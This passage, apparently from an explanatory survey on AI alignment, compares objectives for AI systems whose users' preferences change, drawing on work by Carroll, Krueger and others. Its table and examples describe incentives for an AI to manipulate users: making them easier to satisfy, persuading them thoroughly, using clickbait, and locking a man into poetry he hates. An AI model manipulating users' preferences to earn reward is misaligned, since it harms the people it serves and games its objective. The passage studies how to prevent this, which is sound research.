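Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to decide whose judgment should count when a person's preferences change, and found a fault in each.

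| Whose judgment counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Hers at each moment | The AI gains by making her easier to satisfy |
| Hers at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing, so thorough persuasion pays |
| Hers at the start | The AI may lock in early views, or lead her into a life she comes to hate |
| What hers would have been without the AI | The AI gets no credit for helping her do better than that, and some unwanted influence remains |
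| Hers at each moment, with any influence on it forbidden | Often the AI can do almost nothing |
| Hers right now, ignoring the future | Quick tricks such as clickbait still pay, and the AI is less capable |
| One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Someone must make that choice, and the AI may still lead her away from them |
| Every version of her that could exist | The AI must do at least as well as inaction by all of them, and often only inaction qualifies |

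Scoring by her first preferences, as in the third row, can still give an AI a reason to change them, although it seems to remove any such reason. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate it if he became one. An AI that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry, changes his preferences along the way, and keeps him there while he is miserable. Path-specific objectives, which belong to the fourth row, have the same problem in this case if Derek would have kept his ambition without the AI.

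Carroll and colleagues also argue that no formula can settle the matter alone. Most people think it is wrong to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even if he is glad of the change. But if the videos were exercise classes that he dreaded at first and later loved, the agent would be acting like a good trainer. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so it leaves out whatever makes one wrong and the other right.

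Krueger and colleagues note that having no incentive to change preferences differs from having an incentive to preserve them, and they do not want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence. A path-specific objective fits this aim. If the dinner assistant mentions a new restaurant because its user asked about it, and she comes to love Ethiopian food, the assistant is neither rewarded nor penalized for the change. A safe-shift penalty is stricter and would discourage it. A path-specific objective is still a poor choice for a tutor or a therapist, whose purpose is to change people. A tutor could perhaps be rewarded for what a student knows but not for what the student values, if the two can be told apart.

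*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target. People construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence about them. On this view, designers should ask what a good assistant in a particular role would do. The norms for a waiter allow recommending the noodles and forbid lying about closing time, whichever preferences the customer ends up with. This handles the staged test better than any choice of date. But values and norms change too. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) studied people whose moral preferences shifted over time, and concluded that methods that learn only from people's choices are bad at working out how and why those people changed their minds.

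*Constructive Alignment* treats influence as natural and unavoidable, and proposes rules for how an AI may change someone. The change would have to be limited in size, the person's immediate wants could not end up in lasting conflict with her deeper values, and she would have to endorse the whole process when she looks back. The endorsement requirement has the weakness in the table's second row, since someone who has been completely won over will endorse having been won over. It can rule out influence that people come to regret, but the other rules have to prevent any other harmful influence.

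*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues against falling back on short horizons, because current methods already neglect users' long-term well-being. It recommends that designers of longer-term objectives state whose welfare they are optimizing, over what period, and according to which values. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people usually manage to help one another in acceptable ways, even though they have no agreed theory of how to help someone whose preferences change.

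An agent rewarded only for knowing what someone wants faces a milder form of the problem. It doesn't have to decide which of her preferences should take priority, so designers can pick a date, score its knowledge of her taste on that date, and pick a new date for the next conversation, leaving her free to change in between. But her taste at the start of next week's conversation is partly the result of this week's. In the earlier example, a campaign for noodles leaves only 0.29 bits of uncertainty for the following week. A certainty reward would then reinforce the campaign in the next conversation, unless the agent gets credit only for the current conversation and designers don't select versions of the assistant by how well they do in later ones.
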